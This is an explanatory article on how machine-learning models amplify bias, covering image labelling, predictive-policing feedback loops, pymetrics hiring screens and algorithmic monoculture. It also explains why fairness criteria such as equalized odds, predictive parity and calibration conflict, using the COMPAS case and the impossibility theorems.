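A model trained on unequal records can reproduce the inequality unchanged, widen it or narrow it. In the lending example, a 20-percentage-point gap in repayment becomes a 30-point gap in approvals.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of software that grades English learners' answers, also defines amplification as the gap in the model's output minus the gap in the data, and traces it to two kinds of error. For the lender, these are approving people who will default and refusing people who would repay. In group A, it makes 80 errors of each kind, so they cancel out. In group B, it approves 50 people who will default and refuses 150 who would repay. The difference of 100 people out of 1,000 accounts for the extra 10 points.

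### Why picking the likeliest answer exaggerates a skew

The best-known measurement comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a model to identify what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it, using images of 212 human activities. Their bias score is the share of an activity's images that show a person of a given sex:

$$b(\text{cooking}, \text{man}) = \frac{c(\text{cooking}, \text{man})}{c(\text{cooking}, \text{man}) + c(\text{cooking}, \text{woman})},$$

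where $c$ is the number of images. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images but in only 16% of the model's predictions for new images. Women's lead over men therefore grew from about 33 percentage points to 68. Averaged over all activities, the skew towards the more common sex grew by 5 points, although fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

An invented example shows how a model can widen a gap. Suppose 200 photographs show a woman cooking and 100 show a man cooking, and half of each group are too dark to reveal the person's sex. The model labels the 150 clear photographs correctly, as 100 women and 50 men. For each dark one, its best guess is "woman", because two-thirds of the cooks are women. It reports 250 women out of 300, or 83%. If it instead labelled a random two-thirds of the dark photographs "woman", it would preserve the original 67%, but it would be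 right about only 56% of the dark photographs instead of 67%. Training for accuracy therefore favours labelling them all "woman", which exaggerates the share of women.

The exaggeration should therefore grow as the evidence gets weaker. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* with a model that judged whether a set of 12 faces looked sad or happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but 53% of the training labels were "sad". The researchers varied how accurate the labels were.

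| Training labels | Accuracy of labels | "Sad" in labels | "Sad" in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, apart from a small tilt | 97% | 53% | 53% |
| Judgments by volunteers | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random, with the same tilt | 50% | 53% | 100% |

With random labels, the faces told the model nothing about the answer, so it did best by answering "sad" every time.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) looked for other conditions that affect amplification. They created two artificial groups by inverting some pictures, like photographic negatives, and made inversion more common in one class than in the other, so that it became a clue to the class. Models did not amplify the skew when the clue was worthless. On the simpler pictures, they also did not amplify it when the clue was perfect, because the skew was already at its maximum. Between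 those extremes, models relied on the clue more than the data justified. Early in training, they amplified the skew strongly if the group was easier to recognise than the class, but reduced it if the class was easier to recognise.

Amplification also depended on model size. Very small models amplified the skew the most, probably because they could learn little beyond the easy clue, and medium-sized models amplified it the least. The setting with the least amplification was not the most accurate one, so a developer who tunes a model only for accuracy may make the skew worse.

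### Corrections to the original measure

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found that Zhao and colleagues' score can get the direction of a bias wrong. They re-examined the second dataset from that earlier study, in which about 71% of the people are men. Men appear in only 56% of the photographs with an oven, so ovens are more typical of the women. But the score treats ovens as a male object because men appear in more than half of those photographs. When the model exaggerated the link between ovens and women, the score therefore recorded a 10-point fall in bias.

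The score also mixes up two possible faults. Men's share of the photographs with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. It looked as if the model was seeing keyboards wherever there were men, but it actually found keyboards in men's photographs less often than they occurred. The fault was in how it identified sex, because it labelled too many people at keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky therefore measure the two directions separately. For the effect of group $a$ on a prediction, they use

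$$\Delta_a = P(\text{predicted} \mid a) - P(\text{true} \mid a).$$

For the lender, this is 0 for group A and −10 points for group B.

Much of the amplification in the second dataset came from a badly chosen threshold. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, although 71.2% were. After Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold so that the two figures matched, the average amplification on the original measure fell from 4 points to 0.1 points, without retraining.

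A poor comparison can make amplification look larger than it is. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Women made up 25% of the engineers in its training images but only 10% in the images it generated. Across 62 occupations, the generated images were on average 12.6 points more skewed than the training images.

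However, people who write captions are more likely to mention someone's sex when it is unexpected. The captions mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. The researchers' prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned sex. Among training images whose captions also left it out, 10% of engineers were women, the same share as in the generated images. When Seshadri and colleagues selected captions that resembled the prompts, the average amplification fell to 4.4 points.

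Bias amplification can occur even when each group supplies half of the data, as *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) proves for a simple type of model. Amplification is also harder to measure in balanced data. According to *DPA* (2024), no earlier measure could both identify the direction of a bias in such data and show whether the model had increased or reduced it.

A model with zero amplification can still be unfair, because zero amplification only means that the model matches its labels. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold for COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, but they found a large racial gap in false positive rates at every realistic threshold.

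### How patrols can confirm a prediction

A gap can also grow over time if a model's decisions affect the data it later learns from. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes crimes that residents report from crimes that officers discover on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where the software sends them.

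Suppose a city has one patrol and two districts. The patrol finds a crime on 10% of its visits to district A and 11% of its visits to district B. If visits were divided in proportion to these rates, the patrol would go to B 52.4% of the time. The software that assigns the patrol doesn't have the true rates, so it divides visits in proportion to recorded crimes, and officers add to that record as they find more.

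| B's share of recorded crimes, and so of patrols | B's share of newly discovered crimes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

B's share of new discoveries is always slightly higher than its share of the existing record, so that share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, although its crime rate is only one percentage point higher.

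If the two districts have equal crime rates, the final split depends on chance early in the run. When each district starts with ten recorded crimes, more than a third of runs end with a split of 60 to 40 or more uneven.

The proof describes what happens in the very long run. If crimes occurred exactly at their average rates and both districts started with ten on record, B would reach 90% of patrols only after hundreds of billions of recorded crimes. Patrols concentrate much faster when crime rates differ more or the software forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions for two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. Over 1,000 simulated days, the busier area came to receive every patrol, although the estimates justified only 56.7%.

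That work built on a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of what would happen if Oakland's police used PredPol, a commercial system, to look for drug crime. The system kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions diverged from the estimated rates of drug use. When Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol themselves, the split varied greatly between runs.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. If residents of the two districts report crimes at the true rates and reports carry half the weight, B gets 53.6% of patrols in the long run under Ensign and colleagues' formula, close to the correct 52.4%. The risk is therefore greater for drug possession than for burglary, which victims often report. Reports help less if residents of some areas are reluctant to call the police. In simulations, PredPol's predictions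 remained unreliable even with many reports.

Police forces could also correct for where they patrol. If one of two districts gets 90% of patrols, the software can discard 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other district. In the simulations, this made patrols roughly proportional to the true crime rates.

### What happens in real cities

Simulations of other cities do not always produce the expected racial pattern. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used Baltimore crime records from 2019 and 2020 to compare PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older approach that maps where past crimes cluster. Both produced feedback loops over 300 simulated days, but these mostly concentrated patrols in white neighbourhoods. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, although its bias grew faster. A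 city that went back to hot-spot policing from PredPol might therefore end up with a less fair system.

Evidence from real police forces is more limited. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, which found that PredPol often made many times more predictions for neighbourhoods that were not mostly white than for mostly white ones. This is evidence of unequal predictions but not of a feedback loop, because past policing, real differences in crime or both could produce the same pattern without the gap growing from year to year.

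### People and models that learn from a model's output

A model can also change the judgment of the people who use it. In Glickman and Sharot's main experiment, 50 volunteers saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and called 53% of the sets sad. A model trained on their answers classified 65% as sad. A second group of 50 then judged new sets. They gave an answer, saw the model's, and could then change their own.

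Before seeing any of the model's answers, the second group called 49.9% of the sets sad. Over six rounds with the model, the share they called sad in their first answers rose from 50.7% to 61.4%. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's, so they had learned the bias and were not simply copying the answer on the screen.

The effect did not appear when people took the model's place in the chain. Volunteers who studied the first group's answers called 55% of new sets sad, not significantly more than the first group did. People who then saw those volunteers' answers did not become more biased. The model had more influence partly because it was more biased and partly because people trusted it more. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the model and 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers passed the model off as a person, its influence shrank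 but did not disappear.

In another experiment, researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of financial managers, and 85% showed white men. Participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. The figure hardly changed in a control group that saw abstract patterns instead.

The influence can also be beneficial. When people estimated the percentage of dots on a screen that were moving to the right, working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even on estimates they made before seeing its answer. A model less biased than its users might therefore make them fairer. The experiments lasted a single session, and Glickman and Sharot do not know whether the effects persist. They also did not retrain the model on the second group's answers,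 so they tested each half of the loop separately but not the full loop.

Models can also learn from other models' output, because developers collect training data from websites where such output appears. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases therefore compound with each generation of models. But this is not inevitable. When Taori and Hashimoto (2022) simulated the process for image recognition and text generation in *Data Feedback Loops*, bias stayed more stable if a model's outputs resembled random samples from its training data. In the cooking example, a model that labelled two-thirds of the dark photographs "woman" would pass on the original proportions, while one that always picked the most likely answer would pass on the exaggerated ones.

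### One vendor and 156 employers

Hiring software provides evidence on a much larger scale. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million job applications from the vendor pymetrics. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3.4 million people submitted these applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average, and the researchers assume that employers rejected most of the others without further review.

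The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They adjusted for the number of positions tested and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled rate divided by white rate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
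| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The recommendations pass the four-fifths rule for every group when pooled across positions. But about a quarter of Black applicants' applications, and a seventh of Asian applicants', went to positions where the model's recommendations failed the rule. If the model had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

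Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps in two ways. First, opposite gaps can cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Second, jobs with small gaps can dilute a large gap in another job. Dilution probably explains more here, since hardly any positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Suppose four jobs each attract 250 Black and 250 white applicants, and every model recommends 60% of the white applicants. Three models recommend 58% of the Black applicants and the fourth recommends 42%. The fourth job has an impact ratio of 42 / 60 = 0.70, but the pooled ratio is 54 / 60 = 0.90.

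The choice matters for regulation. The federal guidelines assess each job separately, but New York City's official example for its required bias audits of hiring software appears to merge data from different employers. An auditor who followed that example could approve all of these models.

The adverse impact arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before use. An earlier study, funded by pymetrics, had inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. This may be because a model that passes a check on one set of data can still produce adverse impact among the people who actually apply, but Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed the models.

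### Rejected everywhere

When many employers use the same vendor, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, the same person may fail repeatedly for the same reason. The vendor Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, and some employers shared a model. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and rejection from every position was still more common than expected by chance. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, or only about 20 people.

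The researchers compared their data with the large résumé experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which employers' decisions looked statistically independent. They suggest that the excess in their own data may be specific to centralised screening. But the résumé experiment made its fictitious applicants about equally attractive, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ more, and independent recruiters might also reject the same weak candidates. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor.

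The researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models and obtained results for 939 people. Each person was recommended by at least 52 models, but applicants don't know which employers use the models that would recommend them. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had sought, people had to apply for 25 jobs to reduce their chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

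The study has other limits. Only 40% of applicants stated their race. The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have performed in the job, so they can't tell whether the models rejected good candidates. They also had no data on how human recruiters would have judged the same applicants. Stanford HAI says the tools "increase racial bias", but without that comparison the data can establish only that the gaps exist, because recruiters might have produced smaller or larger ones.

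### The missing comparisons

The evidence that AI systems widen gaps is strongest when their outputs are compared with their training data. Researchers have repeatedly produced this widening in experiments and can explain much of how it arises, though some well-known examples become much smaller with better thresholds and fairer comparisons.

Proofs, simulations and short experiments support the idea that AI systems can widen gaps over time, but testing this in the field for predictive policing would require better police records. For each crime, a city would have to record whether a resident reported it or a patrol discovered it, and where the software had sent officers that day. Researchers could then compare similar districts before and after the software was introduced, using victim surveys to check whether recorded crime had diverged from actual crime.

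The pymetrics records cannot show whether algorithms produce wider gaps than human recruiters would. An employer could find out by randomly assigning applicants for the same job to a recruiter or a model and comparing whom each selects. To learn which makes better choices, the employer would also have to hire a random sample of the people each rejected and see how they perform.

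## Definitions of fairness and why they conflict

A system can show a large gap between groups on one measure of fairness and none on another. People who use different measures can therefore disagree about whether it is biased even when their figures are right. This happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person will reoffend. In the table, "flagged" means a score in that range.

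| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| **Base rate** (reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be scored as risky. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black defendants who reoffended not to be scored as risky.

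Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a flag meant about the same thing for both groups, because 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who use the scores, but it looks very different to defendants whom the tool wrongly classified as future criminals.

ProPublica's and Northpointe's measures both count the 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged but who did not reoffend. ProPublica divided them by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Northpointe's measure divides them by the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, which gives 37%. For white defendants, the corresponding figures are 23% and 41%, so which group looks worse off depends on the denominator.

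Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants remains at stricter cutoffs and that longer criminal records explain only part of it. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

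According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's dataset includes reoffenders whom a consistent cutoff date would have excluded. Correcting this error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, so ProPublica's main finding stands. But the positive predictive values fall, and if the error rates stay the same, the overall value drops from 61% to about 52%.

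### Criteria that compare groups

The dispute is between two of the five criteria that researchers use most often to compare groups. In the table, $Y$ is 1 if a person has the outcome, $\hat{Y}$ is 1 if the system predicts the outcome, $S$ is the person's score and $G$ is their group.

| Criterion | What must be the same in every group | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G)$ |
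| Equalized odds | False positive rate and false negative rate | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G)$ and $P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, G)$ |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rate only | $P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, G)$ |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G)$ |
| Calibration | Chance of the outcome at each score $s$ | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G)$ |

Demographic parity requires groups to share a benefit or burden in proportion to their size. It does not depend on recorded outcomes, which appeals to people who distrust the records or think past injustice caused the differences in them. Chouldechova considers it well suited to jobs and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

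Equalized odds rests on the idea that people who behave alike should face the same risk of a mistake. Two defendants who will stay out of trouble should have the same chance of being wrongly flagged as high risk, whatever their race. Equal opportunity applies this only to people who have the outcome being predicted, such as borrowers who would repay.

Predictive parity and calibration rest on the idea that a decision should mean the same thing for everyone. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one racial group and a 40% risk for another, a judge would have a reason to interpret it differently depending on the defendant's race.

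A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. In the earlier detention example, the court knew every defendant's risk exactly, but the people it detained had an average risk of 60% in group C and 70% in group D. Predictive parity requires these averages to be equal, but they differed because risk above the detention threshold was distributed differently in the two groups.

### Criteria that compare individuals

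All five criteria compare group averages, so a system can satisfy them and still treat particular people badly. A bank could reach demographic parity by approving the best applicants from one group and the worst from another. The second group's defaults would then seem to justify refusing its members in future. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses cases like this to argue that a system should instead be required to treat similar individuals similarly. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) traces the idea to Aristotle's view of justice as consistency.

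Their definition uses a distance $d(x, y)$ between any two people, from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose at hand to 1 for people who are completely different. The system $M$ assigns each person a probability of each decision, and it is fair if

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \leq d(x, y)$$

for every pair, where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a loan, $D$ can simply be the difference in the chance of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

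An ordinary threshold breaks this rule, because an applicant just below it has no chance of a loan and an almost identical applicant just above it is certain to get one. To follow the rule, the lender would have to decide partly by lottery, with a chance of approval that rises gradually with creditworthiness.

The harder problem is who decides which people are similar. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the distance measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They acknowledge that obtaining such a measure is among the most challenging parts of their approach. If the measure includes savings, and past exclusion left one group with less, the lender can refuse that group more often while treating everyone consistently. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only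 when the two groups as a whole are close together on the chosen measure. When they are not, equal selection rates require the lender to treat some similar people from different groups differently, as Benítez-Peña and colleagues also point out.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose comparing each person with an imagined version of the same person. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In notation adapted from *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024),

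$$P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow g}(U) = y \mid X = x, G = g) = P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow g'}(U) = y \mid X = x, G = g).$$

Here $X$ is the person's features, $G \leftarrow g'$ means that the person's group changes to $g'$, and $U$ stands for background facts about the person that stay fixed when the group changes.

Suppose past exclusion has left people in group B with $2,000 less in savings than they would have had in group A, and an applicant from group B has $3,000. If a lender's model uses savings but ignores the group column, changing that column does not affect the applicant's score. But in group A the applicant would have had $5,000 and received a higher score, so the model is not counterfactually fair. A model that instead used savings relative to the group's typical level would be counterfactually fair, because that figure would be the same in either group.

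This adjustment also removes the average difference in savings between the groups, which brings their selection rates closer. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) go further and argue that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity. If so, counterfactual fairness shares the drawback that people with $3,000 may default more often than people with $5,000, whatever the reason they have less.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises a more basic objection. Anyone applying the definition must first choose which imagined world to compare with the real one. An applicant born into another group might have had different schools, neighbours and employers, while an applicant whom employers only started to perceive as a member of that group today would have the same past. The same model can be fair under one comparison and unfair under the other, and no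 dataset records either imagined world.

### Why equal predictive values force unequal errors

Chouldechova showed that the COMPAS figures follow from arithmetic. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. The number who have the outcome is $pN$, and the tool flags all of them except the share it misses:

$$\text{true positives} = pN(1 - \text{FNR}).$$

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, so for every $\text{PPV}$ true positives there are $1 - \text{PPV}$ false ones:

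$$\text{false positives} = pN(1 - \text{FNR}) \times \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}.$$

The false positive rate (FPR) divides these by the $(1-p)N$ people without the outcome, which gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR), any difference in their false positive rates must come from their base rates, and the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people, the base rates are 50% and 30%, and the tool has a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in both groups.

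| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Would reoffend, not flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Would not reoffend, flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Would not reoffend, not flagged | 350 | 610 |
| **Base rate** | 50% | 30% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 350 of 500 = 70% | 210 of 300 = 70% |
| **False negative rate** | 150 of 500 = 30% | 90 of 300 = 30% |
| **False positive rate** | 150 of 500 = 30% | 90 of 700 = 12.9% |

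A harmless person in group E is more than twice as likely to be falsely flagged as one in group F, even though nothing hidden in the tool favors either group.

The developer could lower group E's false positive rate to 12.9% and keep the PPV at 70%, but the false negative rate would rise to 70%, and the tool would catch only 150 of the group's 500 reoffenders. Raising group F's false positive rate to 30% is impossible at that PPV, because even a tool that caught every reoffender in the group would have a false positive rate of only 18.4%. If the developer instead makes both error rates 30% in both groups, the PPV stays at 70% in group E but falls to 50% in group F, where only half of the flags would be correct.

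Using data on real defendants, Chouldechova calculated that if predictive values were kept equal for both groups, changing Black defendants' false positive rate to match white defendants' would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ.

### The theorem about scores

The identity allows all three measures to be equal across the two groups in one case. If a tool flagged only people who were certain to reoffend, its PPV would be 100% and its false positive rate zero in both groups, and it could also miss the same share of reoffenders in each. But if that share were half, an unflagged person would be more likely to reoffend in group E (33%) than in group F (18%).

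Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, close this loophole by considering every score a system gives. They state three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who score 0.3, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
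- **Balance for the positive class:** people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The core of the proof needs only one equation. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it. If a score is calibrated, 100 people who score 0.3 include 30 who have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 30. The average score in the whole group therefore equals its base rate:

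$$(1-p)x + py = p, \quad \text{or} \quad (1-p)x = p(1-y).$$

The two balance conditions make $x$ and $y$ the same in both groups. With a base rate of 50%, the equation becomes $x = 1-y$. With a base rate of 30%, it becomes $x = \tfrac{3}{7}(1-y)$. Both equations hold only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and other solutions exist.

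Equal base rates make it possible for a system to satisfy all three conditions at once, but do not guarantee that it will. Groups C and D in the detention example both had a base rate of 30%, yet their false positive rates were 23% and 9%. When base rates are equal, a system can always satisfy the conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score is useless for choosing between people.

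The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that it therefore applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms, so a court that stopped using COMPAS would still face the conflict.

### Where demographic parity fits

Demographic parity conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, because the average calibrated score in each group equals that group's base rate, so the averages must differ too. Even the perfect lender described earlier would violate demographic parity, approving 800 people from group A and 600 from group B.

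The conflict with equalized odds follows from how errors add up to a selection rate:

$$\text{selection rate} = \text{FPR} + p\,(1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}).$$

If both error rates are the same in two groups with different base rates, the selection rates can match only when the expression in brackets is zero, which means the system selects people with the outcome and people without it at the same rate. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with a hypothetical bank that selects mortgage applications for closer review. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 would repay on time, as would 200 of 2,000 young workers. In both groups, the bank selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. This satisfies both criteria, but choosing 30% of applicants at random would identify those who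 would repay equally well.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, calculate how much a useful system has to give up. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap in selection rates between groups $a$ and $b$, and $\rho$ the larger of the gaps in the two error rates. Within each group,

$$|1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}| \leq \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|p_a - p_b|}.$$

The left side measures how well the system separates people with the outcome from people without it. For a tool with error rates of 30% in both groups, it is 0.4. If the base rates are 50% and 30%, the two gaps must add up to at least 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percentage points. This tool produces exactly that total, because it flags 50% of group E and 42% of group F. Eight points may be tolerable in many settings. If the base rates differed by five points, the minimum would be two.

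### Settling for nearly equal rates

Few institutions need exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, looked at what becomes possible if each measure may differ between groups by a few percentage points. When the measures are the two error rates and accuracy, the share of all combinations of error rates that fall within a tolerance of $\gamma$ is

$$\frac{4\gamma}{\epsilon_p} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{\epsilon_p^2},$$

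where $\epsilon_p$ is the gap in base rates. With a 20-point gap, a tolerance of one point admits 19% of combinations and a tolerance of five points admits 75%.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is harder to handle with a formula, so Bell and colleagues tested it on five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams and Taiwanese loans. In each dataset, they searched for a set of people to select that would keep both error rates and the PPV within the tolerance when 30% of the selections were wrong. They found one for at least one selection size in 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute. Base rates near 50% helped. When the outcome was travel time to work in New York, the search succeeded for many selection sizes, even though base rates ranged from 49% to 69% across racial groups. It never succeeded for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils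 and 9% for urban ones.

This evidence supports less than the paper's title suggests. The search picked people using their true outcomes, which a working model would have to predict. Bell and colleagues recognise that finding such a model is a separate problem, which they leave open.

A tolerance in percentage points can also permit a large relative gap. Suppose a better tool flags 340 of the 500 people in group E who will reoffend and 60 of the 500 who won't. In group F, it flags 216 of 300 and 49 of 700. The false negative rates for E and F are then 32% and 28%, the false positive rates 12% and 7%, and the predictive values 85% and 82%. Every gap is five points or less, yet a person who won't reoffend is still 1.7 times as likely to get a false alarm in group E as in group F, not far below the ratio of 1.9 that ProPublica reported for COMPAS. But false alarms are much rarer than with the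 original tool, falling from 30% to 12% in group E, so better prediction reduces the harm even when the ratio stays high.

### If the base rates are wrong

The theorems take base rates as given, but the COMPAS base rates of 51% and 39% are based on arrests, so part of the difference may come from policing. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

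If the true base rates were equal, the theorem would no longer rule out a fair score, so accurate records could remove the conflict. But correcting the records can also make a tool look less fair. Suppose police catch every reoffender in group E but only three-quarters of those in group F, regardless of whether the tool flagged them. Group F then has 400 reoffenders instead of the recorded 300, and the tool flagged 280 of them instead of 210. It flagged 300 people in group F in total, so its true PPV is 93% for that group, against 70% for group E. It wrongly flagged only 20 of the 600 people in group F who did not reoffend, or 3%, compared with 30% in group E.

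This tool satisfies predictive parity when judged against arrest records but not against actual offences, and the true gap in false alarms is far larger than it appears in the records. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS therefore depends on arrest records being equally complete for both groups, as does any attempt to measure the true error rates. If police instead overlook more of group E's offences, the distortion is reversed.

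### Longer lists of criteria

Adding more criteria to the familiar ones does not settle the conflict between them. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify that two groups are alike in every respect. Each criterion compares an average in one group with the same average in the other. Two groups can match on average income and selection rate, for example, and still differ in how widely incomes vary. Even when base rates are equal, another criterion could always reveal some remaining difference.

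The result is less alarming than it sounds, because any difference between the groups' data counts as a possible violation, even one that nobody would consider unfair. In the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after only two well-chosen criteria was too small to measure. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that developers should choose criteria for the people a system affects. For example, they suggest that courts might prioritize error rates and employers might prioritize selection rates.

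### Who bears each mistake

In medical screening, missing an illness usually does more harm than sending a healthy person for a second test, which is a reason to favour equal false negative rates across groups. Suppose a test is used on two groups of 10,000 people, and in each group it finds 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The disease affects 2% of one group and 1% of the other.

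| | 2% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Sick, missed | 20 | 10 |
| Healthy, flagged | 490 | 495 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 27% | 15% |

The test satisfies equalized odds but not predictive parity. Few patients would object if the follow-up is a blood test. But if it is an operation, doctors would operate on 5.5 healthy people for every sick one in the second group, compared with 2.7 in the first. That difference in predictive value is then a serious reason to use a stricter cutoff for the second group.

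When a court decides whether to detain someone, a false positive can jail a harmless defendant, while a false negative may put a future victim in danger. ProPublica's comparison gives priority to the harmless defendant, while the case for a single threshold gives more weight to future victims. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment when a high-risk flag lengthens a sentence. If a flag added 12 months and nothing else affected the sentence, the COMPAS error rates would give Black defendants who do not reoffend an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who do not reoffend, and Black reoffenders an average of 2.4 months more than white reoffenders. If a high score instead leads to help, such as drug treatment, the people harmed are those the tool misses, and equal false negative rates protect them.

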